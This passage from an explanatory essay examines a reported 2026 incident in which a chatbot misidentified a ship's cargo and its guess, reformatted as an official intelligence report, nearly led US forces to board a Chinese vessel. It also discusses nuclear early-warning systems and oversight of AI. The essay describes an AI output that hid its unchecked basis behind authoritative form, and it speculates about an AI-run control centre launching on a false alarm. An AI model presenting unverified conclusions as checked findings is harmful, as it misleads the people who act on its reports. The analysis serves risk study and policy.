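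ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account of how this happened. The analyst gave the chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

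The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A chatbot's guess about a manifest would probably have prompted questions, but in the format of an official report, the same guess looked as if an analyst had checked it. The analyst passed the claim on without a flag, and no general rule seems to have prevented this. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that, according to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

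A plausibility check on the claim alone might not have caught the error. The United States was at war with Iran and had worried about its nuclear program for decades, and a ship can carry weapons components. The claim fitted a coherent scenario, as did the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in 1979. In both cases, people found the error by checking the data behind the display or the report.

Checking also carried much less risk than it does in a missile alarm. A cargo ship moving at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometers in a day, and the military could have followed it while someone reread the manifest. Delay would have done serious harm only if the ship was about to reach a port where it could unload. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. Acting without checking could have led to an armed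 clash with China. Unless the ship was very close to port, the military should have checked before the aircraft took off.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. The label fits the analyst, who apparently passed on the chatbot's conclusion without checking it. It is less apt for the officials who planned the boarding, because they were trusting a familiar kind of document and seem not to have known that a machine had identified the cargo.

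Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She says there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. The analyst in the ship case could have made the same mistake without a chatbot, but an analysis written by a person would more likely have shown its sources.

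The story rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Officials rejected the chatbot's identification of the cargo, but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the public does not know the correct one.

### Would any algorithm have launched in 1983?

On 1 October 2026, Russian President Vladimir Putin told the Valdai forum, an annual foreign-policy conference, that "any algorithm" would have classified the 1983 signal as unambiguous grounds for retaliation. He meant a strike launched on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. Putin said that an experienced officer had instead doubted the signal and been right. Mamrov (2026) reports the remarks for the Russian broadcaster Vesti in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*.

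Taken literally, the claim is false. A program that waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning is an algorithm, and it would not have launched. A program that applied Bayes' rule with the earlier illustrative numbers for an ordinary shift would not have launched either.

The claim is more convincing if it is about the algorithms that Soviet engineers would actually have built. Oko's own software assigned the alert full confidence. Brookings argues similarly that a system trained on the doctrine of the day might have launched, because the doctrine said that an incoming attack probably required immediate retaliation. It also suggests that an AI-run control center could have interpreted five missiles as an attempt to kill the leadership. But Brookings says the same of "a different officer", and it allows that a very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would.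 Petrov is famous because he was right, so it would be fairer to compare the algorithm with the officer who might have been on duty in his place.

Testing a modern language model on Petrov's case can't easily settle the question, because the story is widely told online and a model that calls five missiles a false alarm may have memorized the answer. A better test would use an unfamiliar false alarm with a different cause, and also include cases of real attacks to catch a model that always advises restraint.

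Few people in this debate want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they disagree about what AI should do before a person decides. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand over that decision, and that the real danger is AI making people more likely to start a war.

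Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, argues that keeping a person in charge isn't enough. Her article, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, appeared the day before CNN's report. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, so it can shape how leaders interpret a warning long before they have to decide whether to launch. Williams asks what human control means if the leader relies on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that people need AI to keep up.

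The ship incident illustrates the first of these problems. People made every decision, but they based those decisions on a machine's error. The second problem affects the waiting rule. If AI helps an opponent strike faster, D rises for everyone who waits, and more alarms become like the one in the car.

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how its nuclear systems could lead to accidental or unauthorized use. She says older reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that governments can test them adequately, but that AI may make both assumptions false. A review could show where AI-generated text enters the warning process and whether it is labeled. Failures that nobody has imagined, like Oko's, would be harder to find.

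Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a security scholar, emphasize the person at the end of the process. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026, they argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI can amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis. The last point usefully corrects the waiting rule, which assumes that leaders can use evidence as soon as it arrives. Extra reports that nobody has time to read delay the decision without improving it.

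Experimental evidence suggests that human judgment is a weak safeguard even without AI. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which several known biases increased support for nuclear strikes. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of US troops rose. The participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions, so the results are weak evidence of how a trained duty officer would judge a sensor reading. They are more relevant to the political leaders who would receive the officer's report.

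In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), Rana Agahi of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes the best case for using AI in warning systems. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms, and that AI could look for patterns in sensor readings that reveal a faulty instrument. It could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile.

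Software of this kind would judge the sensor's reading, which Petrov had to do from memory. A check on speed and altitude might well have helped in 1983, because sunlight on a cloud doesn't climb like a rocket. With a library of known signatures, a new type of missile could look like a false alarm, which is the usual weakness of methods that compare inputs with past data. A signature check would also have passed the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 if the data had included realistic signatures. Agahi adds that deciding whether a real launch is a threat requires political and military context, which AI may lack, and warns against relying too much on AI.

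How engineers connect such a system matters as much as its accuracy. If AI merges all the sensor feeds into one assessment and officers see only the result, they can no longer compare the feeds, which is how officers exposed the false attack in 1979, and a single error can reach everyone at once. Tao similarly recommends that governments using several AI systems train them differently, run them in parallel and never feed one system's output to another. Otherwise, an officer could mistake an error repeated by every system for independent agreement.
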